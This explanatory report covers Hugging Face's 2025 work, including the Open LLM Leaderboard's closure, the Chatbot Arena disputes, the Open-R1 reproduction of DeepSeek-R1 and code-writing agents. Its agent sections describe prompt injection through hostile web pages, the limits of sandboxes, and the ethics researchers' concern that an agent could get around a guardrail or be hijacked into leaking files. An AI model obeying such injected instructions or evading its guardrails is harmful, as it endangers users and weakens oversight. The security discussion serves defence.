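# The Hugging Face blog in 2025: Open-R1, agents and policy submissions

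## The Hugging Face blog and the retirement of its model leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company founded in New York in 2016, runs the most widely used website for sharing AI models and datasets. The site, called the Hub, works much like a code-hosting service. People open an account and upload models for others to download. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from the Hub, the site has been the main global platform for such models since 2019.

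A model on the Hub typically has open weights, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A fully open model also comes with its training data and code.

Three groups of Hugging Face staff write the posts relevant to this report. Research engineers report on the models and software they build, ethics researchers write essays on how people should and shouldn't use AI, and policy staff publish the company's submissions to governments. Company posts appear in the blog's main feed and link to a public copy of the text on GitHub. "Community articles" look nearly the same, but they come from the account of a user or an organisation on the Hub, and outsiders can write them. The label doesn't reliably show who wrote a post, since updates #2 and #3 of Open-R1, a project that Hugging Face's own engineers led, both carry it.

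The posts assume readers know some terms for training methods. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on examples of the output they want. If a stronger model wrote those examples, the method is called distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model tries answers without needing examples to copy, and training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward, such as a point for each correct solution to a maths problem. Developers use these methods to make reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps (a reasoning trace) before they answer.

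An AI agent is software in which a model plans and takes several actions towards a goal. A code agent acts by writing and running program code instead of filling in preset tool calls. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, ethics researchers at Hugging Face, call a system fully autonomous when it writes and runs its own code beyond predefined constraints. In robotics, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

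The main posts of 2025 came early in the year:

- January: "AI Agents Are Here. What Now?", by the ethics researchers, who followed it in February with a paper against building fully autonomous agents
- January: the launch of Open-R1, an attempt to rebuild the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in public, with updates in February and March
- February: an open copy of OpenAI's Deep Research, built as a code agent, and the π0 robot models for LeRobot, the company's robotics library
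- March: the company's submission to the White House on the US AI Action Plan
- June: SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model

### The Open LLM Leaderboard, 2023 to 2025

In March 2025, Hugging Face also closed the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had become one of the best-known features of its site. The public leaderboard ranked language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks.

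Hugging Face started the leaderboard after a team there tried in 2023 to reproduce and compare the scores that several developers had published for their models, and found it nearly impossible. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, a June 2024 post by the leaderboard's maintainers, explains that the published scores came without code that others could run and often rested on prompts chosen to give the model its best chance. (The Open-R1 engineers ran into similar trouble with published scores in 2025.) The team therefore decided to test models itself. Users submitted them, and Hugging Face ran each one on the same questions, in the same order, with one fixed version of a public testing program from the research group EleutherAI. Within a year it had scored more than 7,400 models, and around 300,000 people a month were using the site.

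By then, models had reached the human baseline on three of the tests, including MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge. Once scores bunch near the top, which is called saturation, a further gain is weak evidence of which model is better. There were also signs of contamination, where a model has trained on the test questions or close copies of them, so its score partly measures memory. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had ended up in some of the datasets developers used for fine-tuning.

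Some of the tests also contained errors. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU's questions. Hugging Face acknowledged a fault in its own GSM8K setup, which treated a colon as the end of an answer and so cut wordy models off early. Several models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, had scored zero for reasons like this and later did respectably on harder maths.

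The June 2024 rebuild replaced every test. MMLU-Pro and GPQA tested knowledge. MMLU-Pro offered ten answer options instead of four, and GPQA used science questions that domain experts had written to be hard for people outside their field. MuSR consisted of murder mysteries and similar puzzles about a thousand words long. The hardest level of MATH contained competition problems, IFEval tested whether a model followed explicit formatting instructions, and BIG-Bench Hard combined 23 tasks in logic and language.

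The maintainers also changed the arithmetic. On a four-option test, blind guessing gets 25%, so a raw score of 25% shows no knowledge at all. The new leaderboard set guessing to 0 and a perfect score to 100:

normalised score = 100 × (raw score − guessing score) / (100 − guessing score)

A model that answers 40% of questions correctly on a four-option test therefore gets a normalised score of (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20%. Meta's Llama 3 70B, before its chat training, had a similar normalised score of 19.67 on GPQA, which has four options. The chat version had 4.92, which means it answered under 29% of questions correctly. Raw averages had made MMLU-Pro look harder than GPQA, and normalising reversed the order.

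However, subtracting the guessing score does not reward a model for answering "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examines popular leaderboards and finds that MMLU-Pro, GPQA and IFEval generally give that answer no credit. A developer seeking a higher rank therefore still did better with a model that guessed.

Marking faults continued after the rebuild. Hugging Face ran every model through one program, which made the scores comparable but also spread the program's mistakes across all of them. In February 2025 it re-scored 3,751 submissions because the program had rejected correct maths answers over their formatting. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the average on the maths test rose by 4.66 percentage points and some models moved more than 200 places overall.

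The leaderboard closed a month later. Clémentine Fourrier, who led the company's evaluation work, announced the closure in a thread on the leaderboard's discussion page titled "It's been a wild ride, folks:)". Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives 13 March 2025 as the date when submissions had ended, with 4,576 models on the second version. He reports that the maintainers closed it because models were improving at reasoning and agentic work, which the six tests did not assess. Fourrier puts the total over both versions at 11,000 models. The team has kept the results online as an archive.

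This complaint differs from the one in 2024. San Joaquin and colleagues distinguish saturation, where scores approach the maximum, from task obsolescence, where the task is no longer relevant. They suggest that a contaminated benchmark may only need repair, while an obsolete one typically needs full retirement. By that reasoning, the 2024 rebuild and the 2025 closure both look defensible. But Hugging Face could have kept the leaderboard and picked a third set of tests. The computing required may have counted against that. The evaluations ran on spare time on the company's cluster, and testing an agent takes far more computing than marking multiple-choice answers.

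It is also unclear how much the ranking measured. Kearns took the BIG-Bench Hard results of 4,395 models from the leaderboard and applied factor analysis, the method psychologists use to infer abilities from test scores. One factor dominated, and it appeared to be a proxy for model size. When two models differed greatly in size, comparing their scores may have added little to comparing their parameter counts.

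### Chatbot Arena and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

On 14 March burtenshaw, a colleague of Fourrier's, posted a list of leaderboards that readers could use instead. He called Chatbot Arena "the first port of call". The others were specialised, such as GAIA for agents and RewardBench for the reward models that score answers during training. He thought relying on several leaderboards was healthier than "leaning on a single company to evaluate all LLMs".

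An angry user replied that the old leaderboard had needed only new test sets every few months, and that without it independent developers had nowhere to compare their models with those of big companies. Quazim0t0, a hobbyist, thanked the team, recalled reaching 112th place, and asked whether anyone knew a solid way to test his models now.

They had a point, because the Arena served a different purpose. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* had recommended the Open LLM Leaderboard for finding the best base models (those without chat training) and the Arena for the best chat models. The Arena was also much smaller, with 243 public models in early 2025. Fourrier herself had been sceptical of the format, and the title of her 2024 interview with Latent Space placed leaderboards above arenas.

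Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as an academic project. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also common in sports rankings, in which the gap between two scores gives the chance that one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

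A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their matchups, and one with an 11-point lead wins just under 52%. Visitors ask new questions every day, so the Arena cannot become outdated as a fixed test does.

Within a month, the Arena had gone wrong in another way. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, the organisers admitted that Meta had entered a version of its new Llama 4 that it had customised to please human voters. They said Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the version that people could download.

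At the end of April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a much broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Drawing on two million Arena votes, they found that some companies privately tested many unreleased model variants and published only the score they liked. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 such variants from Meta, or 43 including the Arena's separate vision leaderboard, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic labs.

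Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good, because the highest score probably owes more to luck than the others do. Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site with two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their simulation is less reliable, because one passage of the paper's May 2025 version puts the gain at about 100 points from ten variants and another puts it at about 50 points from twenty.

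The second charge concerned unequal access to data. A company whose model appears in a vote can collect the visitor's prompt and train on it. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. The organisers had also quietly all but stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though they officially listed only 47 as retired. To test how much the data helped, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with varying amounts of it. Increasing the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Singh and colleagues disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

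LMArena disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It wrote that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It estimated the actual gain from private testing at around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and said this gain shrank to zero as new votes came in.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as an open model. LMArena put open models' share at 40.9% and objected to a figure of 8.8% in the paper, but a figure that low covers only fully open models. Singh and colleagues estimated 8.9% for fully open models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, which add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

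LMArena's reply is convincing on the two identical copies, whose margins of error overlap, and on ArenaHard, which uses a model as the judge and so cannot show a gain in human votes. It is weaker on private testing. Fresh votes correct for luck, but not for a company picking a variant because its style pleases Arena visitors, since that advantage lasts however many of them vote. LMArena regards this as helping providers find their best models, which is hard to reconcile with the Llama 4 episode. If the policy was as clear as LMArena maintained, it is odd that the reply promised to state explicitly, in a future version, that everyone may test multiple variants.

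The organisers also promised to mark retired models and, if a provider had tested more than ten variants at once, to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. They did not adopt the paper's first recommendation, a ban on withdrawing scores. Kearns notes that the Open LLM Leaderboard, by contrast, made every result public and permanent on submission to discourage selective reporting.

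Reiter (2025), who had counted the Arena among the two leaderboards he respected most, suspected that tests closer to real use predict usefulness better than multiple-choice questions do but are easier to game. Even when people vote honestly, the rankings depend on what they ask. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reports that Arena rankings differ sharply by type of prompt, particularly in mathematics and data processing.

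### Community Evals

Hugging Face's evaluation team has not resumed testing every model that users submit. Its page instead offers the lighteval program for running benchmarks, a guidebook on evaluation, and instructions for building a leaderboard.

The larger change came on 4 February 2026 with Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026). The post reports MMLU scores above 91% but says that models that ace such tests still can't reliably browse the web or write production code. Each model's page on the Hub now stores its scores, other users can propose more, and each benchmark's page ranks them. A "verified" badge marks results that can be reproduced. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) explains that anyone can see who changed a score and when, because the Hub keeps its files under version control. The team's combined table, OpenEvals'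 *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* (2026), covers 11 benchmarks and lists only open models.

Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the system's documentation, names MMLU-Pro and GPQA among its example benchmarks, and both were on the retired leaderboard. The hobbyists can post scores again, though they now have to find the computing time themselves. The system also brings back self-reported scores, which the 2023 team had built its leaderboard to avoid, so a lot depends on how many entries earn the badge.

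## Open-R1: rebuilding a reasoning model in public

Hugging Face had used its leaderboard to check the scores that developers published. With Open-R1, its engineers tried to check how DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, had trained DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. R1 did about as well on maths and coding tests as o1, a reasoning model whose training method OpenAI had kept secret. DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights and described the training in a report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). By September, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, people had downloaded R1 from the Hub 10.9 million times.

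DeepSeek released R1's weights but kept back the training data and training code. The launch post, Hugging Face's *Open-R1* (2025), lists what this left unknown: how DeepSeek had put its reasoning data together, which training settings worked best for models of different sizes, and how much computing and data a reasoning model needs. DeepSeek called R1 open source because anyone could use it without restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model* (2025) reported that Elie Bakouch, one of the engineers leading Open-R1, disputed that description.

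People who have only the weights can run and fine-tune R1, but they can't confirm that the published method produced it, and they can't apply the method to another model without guessing many of the details. Hugging Face wanted to rebuild the missing data and code in public so that anyone could test DeepSeek's claims and train similar or better models, perhaps in fields such as medicine. The team also promised to write up its failures to save others computing time. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer on the project, later told Scientific American that outsiders can hardly judge whether a model is dangerous if developers don't share most of the process.

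One reader of the launch post commented that the project couldn't be called a reproduction without evaluation scores, and a team member replied that they weren't claiming to have reproduced R1 yet. Another reader pointed out that a faithful copy needs the same data and settings, because without them nobody can tell whether a different score comes from the data or from a mistake in the method. The same team member answered that DeepSeek had never released such details and that the team would have to make its best guesses.

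### DeepSeek's method and the three-step plan

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, using only reinforcement learning. A program checked each final answer against the correct one, or ran the model's code on test cases, and gave a reward if it passed. The model received a second reward for placing its reasoning between set markers. During training, R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024, an American school maths competition with 30 problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

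R1-Zero's reasoning traces were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek began training R1 by fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand readable traces. After a round of reinforcement learning, it used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct traces, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned on all of them. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. DeepSeek then used the same 800,000 examples to distil R1 into six smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

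Hugging Face's plan took the easiest part first:

1. Distil R1 into small models, as DeepSeek had done.
2. Repeat the pure reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, which would need large new sets of maths, reasoning and coding problems.
3. Take a base model all the way to a finished reasoning model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### How GRPO works

The reinforcement learning in steps 2 and 3 uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the main one, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. This is difficult for reasoning models, which often revise or contradict what they wrote earlier. GRPO does without the second model. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

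A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers, and A_i is the answer's "advantage". Suppose a model gives four answers with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. If only one of the four were correct, its advantage would be about 1.73, so a rare success gets more weight. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, no reward differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The Open-R1 code lets users filter problems by how often a model solves them, which helps them avoid such questions.

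The full formula, which training tries to maximise, adds two limits on how quickly the model changes:

J = average over the group of [min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D_KL]

The ratio ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Once a good answer's ratio passes 1 + ε, making that answer more likely brings no further gain. D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps. For R1's first round it set ε to 10, so the limit applied only after a good answer had become 11 times as likely.

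DeepSeek found that PPO could nearly match GRPO on a maths test after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage is that it needs less compute. Hugging Face added GRPO to TRL, its library for training language models, within about a week of launching Open-R1.

### The maths dataset

Hugging Face's Open-R1 team began by re-running DeepSeek's six distilled models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The team's scores, reported in *Open-R1* update #1, were all within 3.3 points of DeepSeek's. Producing new reasoning traces from R1 was harder. Traces averaged about 6,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and some ran past 20,000. R1 fits on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but that left memory for only eight requests at a time. With 32 chips, the team could run 32 requests at a time.

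By update #2 of Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), the team was using 512 H100s. It had R1 answer 400,000 maths problems at least twice each and used Math-Verify to compare the final answers with the reference answers. R1 had at least one correct answer for 55% of the problems. This probably understates R1's ability, because some reference answers were blank or in a form Math-Verify couldn't read, and the team limited every trace to 16,000 tokens. Using a Llama model as a second marker recovered 28,000 problems that Math-Verify had rejected. The final dataset, OpenR1-Math-220k, contains about 220,000 problems.

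The team then fine-tuned a Qwen maths model with 7 billion parameters on the 94,000 problems that worked best. The resulting model, OpenR1-Qwen-7B, scored 90.6 on MATH-500 and 36.7 on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 91.6 and 43.3 in the same table. Hugging Face described this as matching DeepSeek, which is reasonable because the gaps are five problems out of 500 and two out of 30.

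### Code and the 2024 programming olympiad

The team turned to programming next. Codeforces, a programming contest website, publishes only the shorter tests for its problems, so datasets built from the site contain only those. The engineers took seven problems for which R1's program had passed all the public tests and submitted the programs to Codeforces. All seven failed the full tests. Reinforcement learning with such weak tests would reward a model for writing wrong programs. DeepSeek had faced the same obstacle and used an earlier model to write tougher tests for its own set of contest problems. It kept the tests that correct human solutions passed and incorrect ones failed.

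Hugging Face instead chose the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a competition for school students, because its tests are public. Update #3 of *Open R1* (2025) describes how the team built a benchmark from the 2024 problems and ran more than 40 models on it under contest rules, which allow 50 submissions per problem and give partial credit for solving easier versions. The team also created OlympicCoder by fine-tuning two Qwen coding models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on R1's solutions to Codeforces problems.

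Both OlympicCoder models beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the larger one also beat R1, which had generated its training examples. No model reached the medal threshold, the median contestant's score, though o1 came close to bronze. Hugging Face cited OlympicCoder to support its argument in a submission to the White House.

The result is impressive for models of that size, but narrow. OlympicCoder beat general models on contest problems, the only kind it had trained on, and the team used only R1's solutions in C++, the main language of such contests. The team warned that its rule for choosing submissions, which preferred programs with longer traces, may have penalised models that don't reason at length, including the Qwen model behind OlympicCoder. OlympicCoder's improvement over that model may therefore look larger than it was.

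### Packing, filtering and other surprises

One of the most useful findings was that "packing" training examples hurt performance. Developers often join examples end to end and cut the result into blocks of equal length, so that the chips don't waste effort on padding. A Qwen model trained this way on R1's traces could barely solve any problems on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Without packing, the score rose steadily before levelling off. The team attributed the difference to the length of R1's traces, which meant that a question and its answer often landed in different blocks. It suspected that the gap was exaggerated because the model had trained on C++ and LiveCodeBench tests Python, but packing did worse on every dataset the team tried.

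Models did slightly worse when trained on traces that R1 wrote after seeing the contest organisers' explanation of the solution, though the engineers had also expected this to improve the traces. Raising the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, had a much larger effect. Each doubling, up to twice the rate the team normally used for Qwen, added almost 10 points on LiveCodeBench.

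Incorrect training data did surprisingly little harm. The team drew 200,000 maths examples at random and made several filtered versions of the set. The strictest kept only the 71,200 answers that both Math-Verify and a Llama model had marked correct. After 40 training steps, the model trained on the strictest set scored 72% on MATH-500, compared with 61% for the one trained on unfiltered data. The gap later shrank, and having more examples became an advantage even though some contained errors. Each model went through its dataset once, so the unfiltered one had almost three times as many examples to learn from, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality.

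Other groups were finding that a few good examples could be enough. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes LIMO, which reached leading scores on many maths tests with only 817 examples, and OpenThinker-32B, which used 114,000 examples to match or beat DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model. LIMO's developers suggest that the model had already learned the maths while learning to predict text, and that the examples only help it use that knowledge. If so, a trace with a wrong final answer may still be useful, because it shows the model how to work through a problem.

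### OpenR1-Distill-7B and the trouble with AIME scores

On 26 May 2025, the team released Mixture-of-Thoughts, a set of 350,000 checked traces in maths, coding and science, and OpenR1-Distill-7B, a model trained on it with just eight chips. On the model's page, Hugging Face sets its scores beside those of DeepSeek's distilled model:

| Benchmark | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
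|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 39.4 | 37.4 |

DeepSeek's model received four different scores on AIME 2024 with the same weights. It scored 43.3 in February, 51.3 here, and 50.8 in another table in the project's repository, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025). DeepSeek itself had reported 55.5.

Much of the spread comes from the test having only 30 problems. A reasoning model's output is partly random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. If every AIME problem were a coin flip, the score from one attempt at the test would have a standard deviation of about 9 points, or nearly three problems. Averaging 64 attempts would cut that to about 1 point. The February scores all correspond to whole numbers of problems, which suggests the team ran the test once. The 50.8 and 51.3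 are both averages over 64 attempts, and they differ by only half a point.

That still leaves DeepSeek's 55.5 unexplained. Hugging Face thought the remaining differences probably came from the number of attempts, which DeepSeek hadn't given for each benchmark. But in an expanded version of its paper, DeepSeek states that it used 64 for AIME, the same as Hugging Face. The two teams also used the same length limit and randomness setting. Chance would rarely produce a gap of nearly 5 points between two such averages, and for the largest Llama model the gap was 7. Something else must have differed, perhaps the prompt or the program that read the answers.

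The five published MATH-500 scores for DeepSeek's 7B model range only from 91.6 to 94.5. OpenR1-Distill-7B scored 89.0, below all of them, so it is probably a little weaker at this kind of maths. Its lead over DeepSeek's model on AIME is too small to be meaningful. Hugging Face came close to DeepSeek's result with fewer than half as many training examples, all of which it published.

### Whether distilling R1 counts as reproducing it

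In March, update #3 said the main pieces were in place for steps 1 and 2. The team planned to apply GRPO to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in the following weeks and derive its own versions of R1-Zero. The repository does not announce such a model. Its news list ends with the May release and marks only step 1 as complete.

Step 1 tested one of DeepSeek's claims, that a small model can learn to reason from R1's traces without any reinforcement learning. For many users, this is also the claim that matters. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0 on AIME 2024. A model of the same size distilled from R1 scored 72.6. Small models are also cheap to run. *Reliable 'reasoning' AI agents may be just around the corner* (Meyer, 2025) reports that a Hugging Face researcher expected agents with strong reasoning skills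 could soon run on people's own computers and phones.

Distilling R1 requires R1 itself, so OpenR1-Distill-7B can't be used to test DeepSeek's central claim that reinforcement learning gave R1 its abilities. Open-R1 supplied working code and data for testing that claim, but no large-scale result of its own.

A shortage of chips doesn't fully explain this, because Hugging Face had used 512 H100s to produce its maths traces, and DeepSeek later put the computing cost of R1-Zero at about $202,000, for 198 hours on 512 H800s. But in March, Hugging Face's engineers were still working out how to run GRPO across several servers and had just discovered how few programming problems came with reliable tests.

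Other groups did reproduce the reinforcement learning, mostly on a small scale. The TinyZero project trained a 3-billion-parameter model for less than $30, and the model began to check and correct its own work, which DeepSeek had called an "aha moment". Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter maths model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey from May 2025, found that replications using open data had reached performance comparable to DeepSeek's, some by fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning.

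These replications also raised a doubt about where the reasoning comes from. Qwen models improved a lot under GRPO, but in early 2025 people could not get similar gains from Llama 3. Researchers at Sea AI Lab showed that some base models reflect on their answers when prompted, before any reinforcement learning. Perhaps the training mostly brings out habits the base model picked up from the web. DeepSeek has since acknowledged that its base model was trained on a large amount of reasoning text, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

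DeepSeek tested this by training Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before o1 and so could not have learned from o1's output. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary chat version, which is good evidence that the method helps. But DeepSeek also reported that its early attempts with another 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one brought no meaningful gains. The difference suggests that the choice of base model matters a great deal.

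DeepSeek disclosed much more when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of its paper in September 2025. It put the total computing cost of turning the base model into R1 at $294,000, and described the problems it used for training, including 26,000 in maths and 17,000 in programming. Tunstall, one of the referees, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek hadn't trained R1 on OpenAI's output. But he thought the replications meant there was no need to assume it had, since "you can get very high performance just using pure reinforcement learning".

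In *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand". In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critic of the *Nature* paper objected that the training data remained opaque and the work hard to reproduce. Both have a point, because DeepSeek had explained its method in detail but hadn't published the data with the paper. In the expanded version, DeepSeek says it is releasing its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, but gives the address as "xxx".

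Another group eventually released a fully open reasoning model. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents a family of models with their data, code and intermediate versions from every stage of training. The largest reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think 32B, comes close to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 32B on reasoning tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Researchers can trace its reasoning back to its training data. They can also use another model in the release, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, to study how a base model's training data affects reinforcement learning, the question that the Qwen and Llama experiments had left open.

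## Code-writing agents and the case against full autonomy

At the turn of 2025, a few weeks before Open-R1 began, Hugging Face engineers released smolagents, a Python library that lets a language model act by writing programs. Within weeks, the company's ethics researchers recommended that nobody develop fully autonomous agents. Their example was an agent that writes and runs its own code.

### How a code agent works

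Most agents act through tool calls. The model outputs the name of a tool, such as a web search, and its inputs, usually as JSON, a structured text format. Another program runs the tool and returns the result. With smolagents, the model writes a short piece of Python instead. *The smolagents version* (Imankulov, 2026) describes how this works in a loop. The model produces reasoning and some code, the library runs the code, and whatever the code prints or returns goes back to the model, which then writes the next piece. The loop ends when the model calls a function named "final_answer" or runs out of steps.

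Suppose someone wants to know which of five countries sells a phone most cheaply. An agent that makes one tool call at a time needs a price and an exchange rate for each country, so it makes ten calls. A code agent can write this:

```python
prices = {}
for country in ["Brazil", "Canada", "India", "Japan", "Norway"]:
    prices[country] = get_price(country) * get_exchange_rate(country)
print(min(prices, key=prices.get))
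```

The program still does ten lookups, but the model writes one action and reads one result, and Python does the arithmetic. Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, the library's introduction, adds that code can store the output of one step, such as an image, for a later one, and that models have seen plenty of code in training.

The Decoder's *Hugging Face's Smolagents framework simplifies building AI agents* reported the company's claim that writing code cuts the number of steps by 30%. The figure comes from *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically required several tools and gave the reduction as "up to 30%". The best model, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, came closest to that figure. It needed an average of 5.5 turns with code and 7.6 with JSON, and it solved 74.4% of the tasks with code and 52.4%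 with JSON. Averaged over all 17 models, code reduced the number of turns by only about 5%.

That average understates the savings from code, because the test stopped every attempt after ten turns and weak models mostly hit the limit whichever format they used. All 17 models are now old, and current ones may save more by using code. But Wang and colleagues suspected that some companies had trained their models specifically to use JSON, and more of that training would narrow the gap.

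In February 2025, Hugging Face engineers gave themselves 24 hours to build a code-agent copy of Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that browses the web to answer difficult questions. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's powerful 'Deep Research' upgrade got an open source replica*, the copy scored 55.15% on the GAIA benchmark, compared with 67.36% for OpenAI's version. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 9.7% without any agent software.

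This was a remarkable result for a day's work. Hugging Face announced the copy as "an entirely open agent" but mentioned in the same post that it ran on OpenAI's closed model o1. Outsiders could therefore read the agent's code but couldn't inspect the model. Princeton researchers later ran the agent with 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their results page, *HF Open Deep Research*, lists no run with the best available trade-off between accuracy and cost.

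### What the documentation advises about safety

By default, smolagents runs the model's code on the user's own computer. Hugging Face's tutorial *Secure code execution* calls this "inherently risky". A model may write a harmful command by mistake, or someone may have tampered with the model. Strangers may misuse an agent that is open to the public. An agent that browses the web may load a page containing hostile instructions and follow them, an attack known as prompt injection.

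As a first layer of protection, the engineers wrote their own Python interpreter. It runs the code one operation at a time, blocks any package the user hasn't authorised, and stops a loop after a million iterations. They admit that it isn't completely secure. If a user authorises an image-editing package, for example, the model could fill the hard drive with thousands of pictures.

The tutorial therefore recommends a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a Docker container or a machine rented from the company E2B, but warns that no solution is completely safe. What looks like an earlier wording was less firm, presenting the sandbox as an option for people who wanted to be "extra cautious". Hugging Face's 2026 reference page, *Python code executors*, describes the local interpreter as "suitable for running untrusted code", which seems to conflict with the tutorial.

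A sandbox also protects the user's computer better than it protects the user's accounts. In the simplest E2B setup, the sandbox receives the generated code and the agent's state, while the user's passwords and access tokens stay outside it. This setup didn't work for systems in which one agent calls another, so in the tutorial users move the whole system into the sandbox, along with their Hugging Face access token. Harmful code there can't delete files on the user's computer, but it might be able to use the token.

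### Five levels of control

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli set out the case against full autonomy three times in early 2025. They began with a blog post on 13 January, Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025). The paper followed in February, and in March they wrote an essay for MIT Technology Review. Their central claim is that risks to people grow as people hand over more control. The post divides agents into five levels:

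| Level | What the model does | Who controls what |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that doesn't affect what the program does next | The developer controls all functions and when they run |
| Router | Chooses between paths that the developer wrote | The developer controls the functions; the system controls when each runs |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and its inputs | The developer controls the functions and when they run; the system controls how |
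| Multi-step agent | Decides whether to continue and what to do next | The developer controls the high-level functions; the system controls which to run, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | The developer defines high-level functions; the system controls all possible functions and when they run |

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) shortens the last entry to "System", so the developer no longer shares control.

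Their method is qualitative. They collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorted the promised benefits and feared harms under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. For each value they then asked what happens as autonomy increases, and they found three patterns:

- Some risks are inherent, because they come from the underlying model and exist at every level. Language models make false statements whether or not they control anything.
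- Other risks are amplified. An error in a simple program may lead it to pick the wrong tool, while in a multi-step agent one error leads to more.
- Sometimes benefit and risk grow together. A more autonomous agent can help with more tasks, but it is also more likely to replace someone's job.

The paper marks risk as rising with autonomy for nine of the 14 values and as mixed for the other five. A value can show more than one pattern.

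The argument about code is clearest in the discussion of security. At the first four levels, the developer decides what code the agent can use and can block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes new code can cause breaches the developer didn't foresee. Mitchell and colleagues worry most about safety, because an agent might design a process that gets around a guardrail. In surgery or missile control, that guardrail may be protecting lives. One failure can also lead to others. If an attacker hijacks an agent and has it send out confidential files, the attacker can use them to damage the user's reputation or finances and to find further targets.

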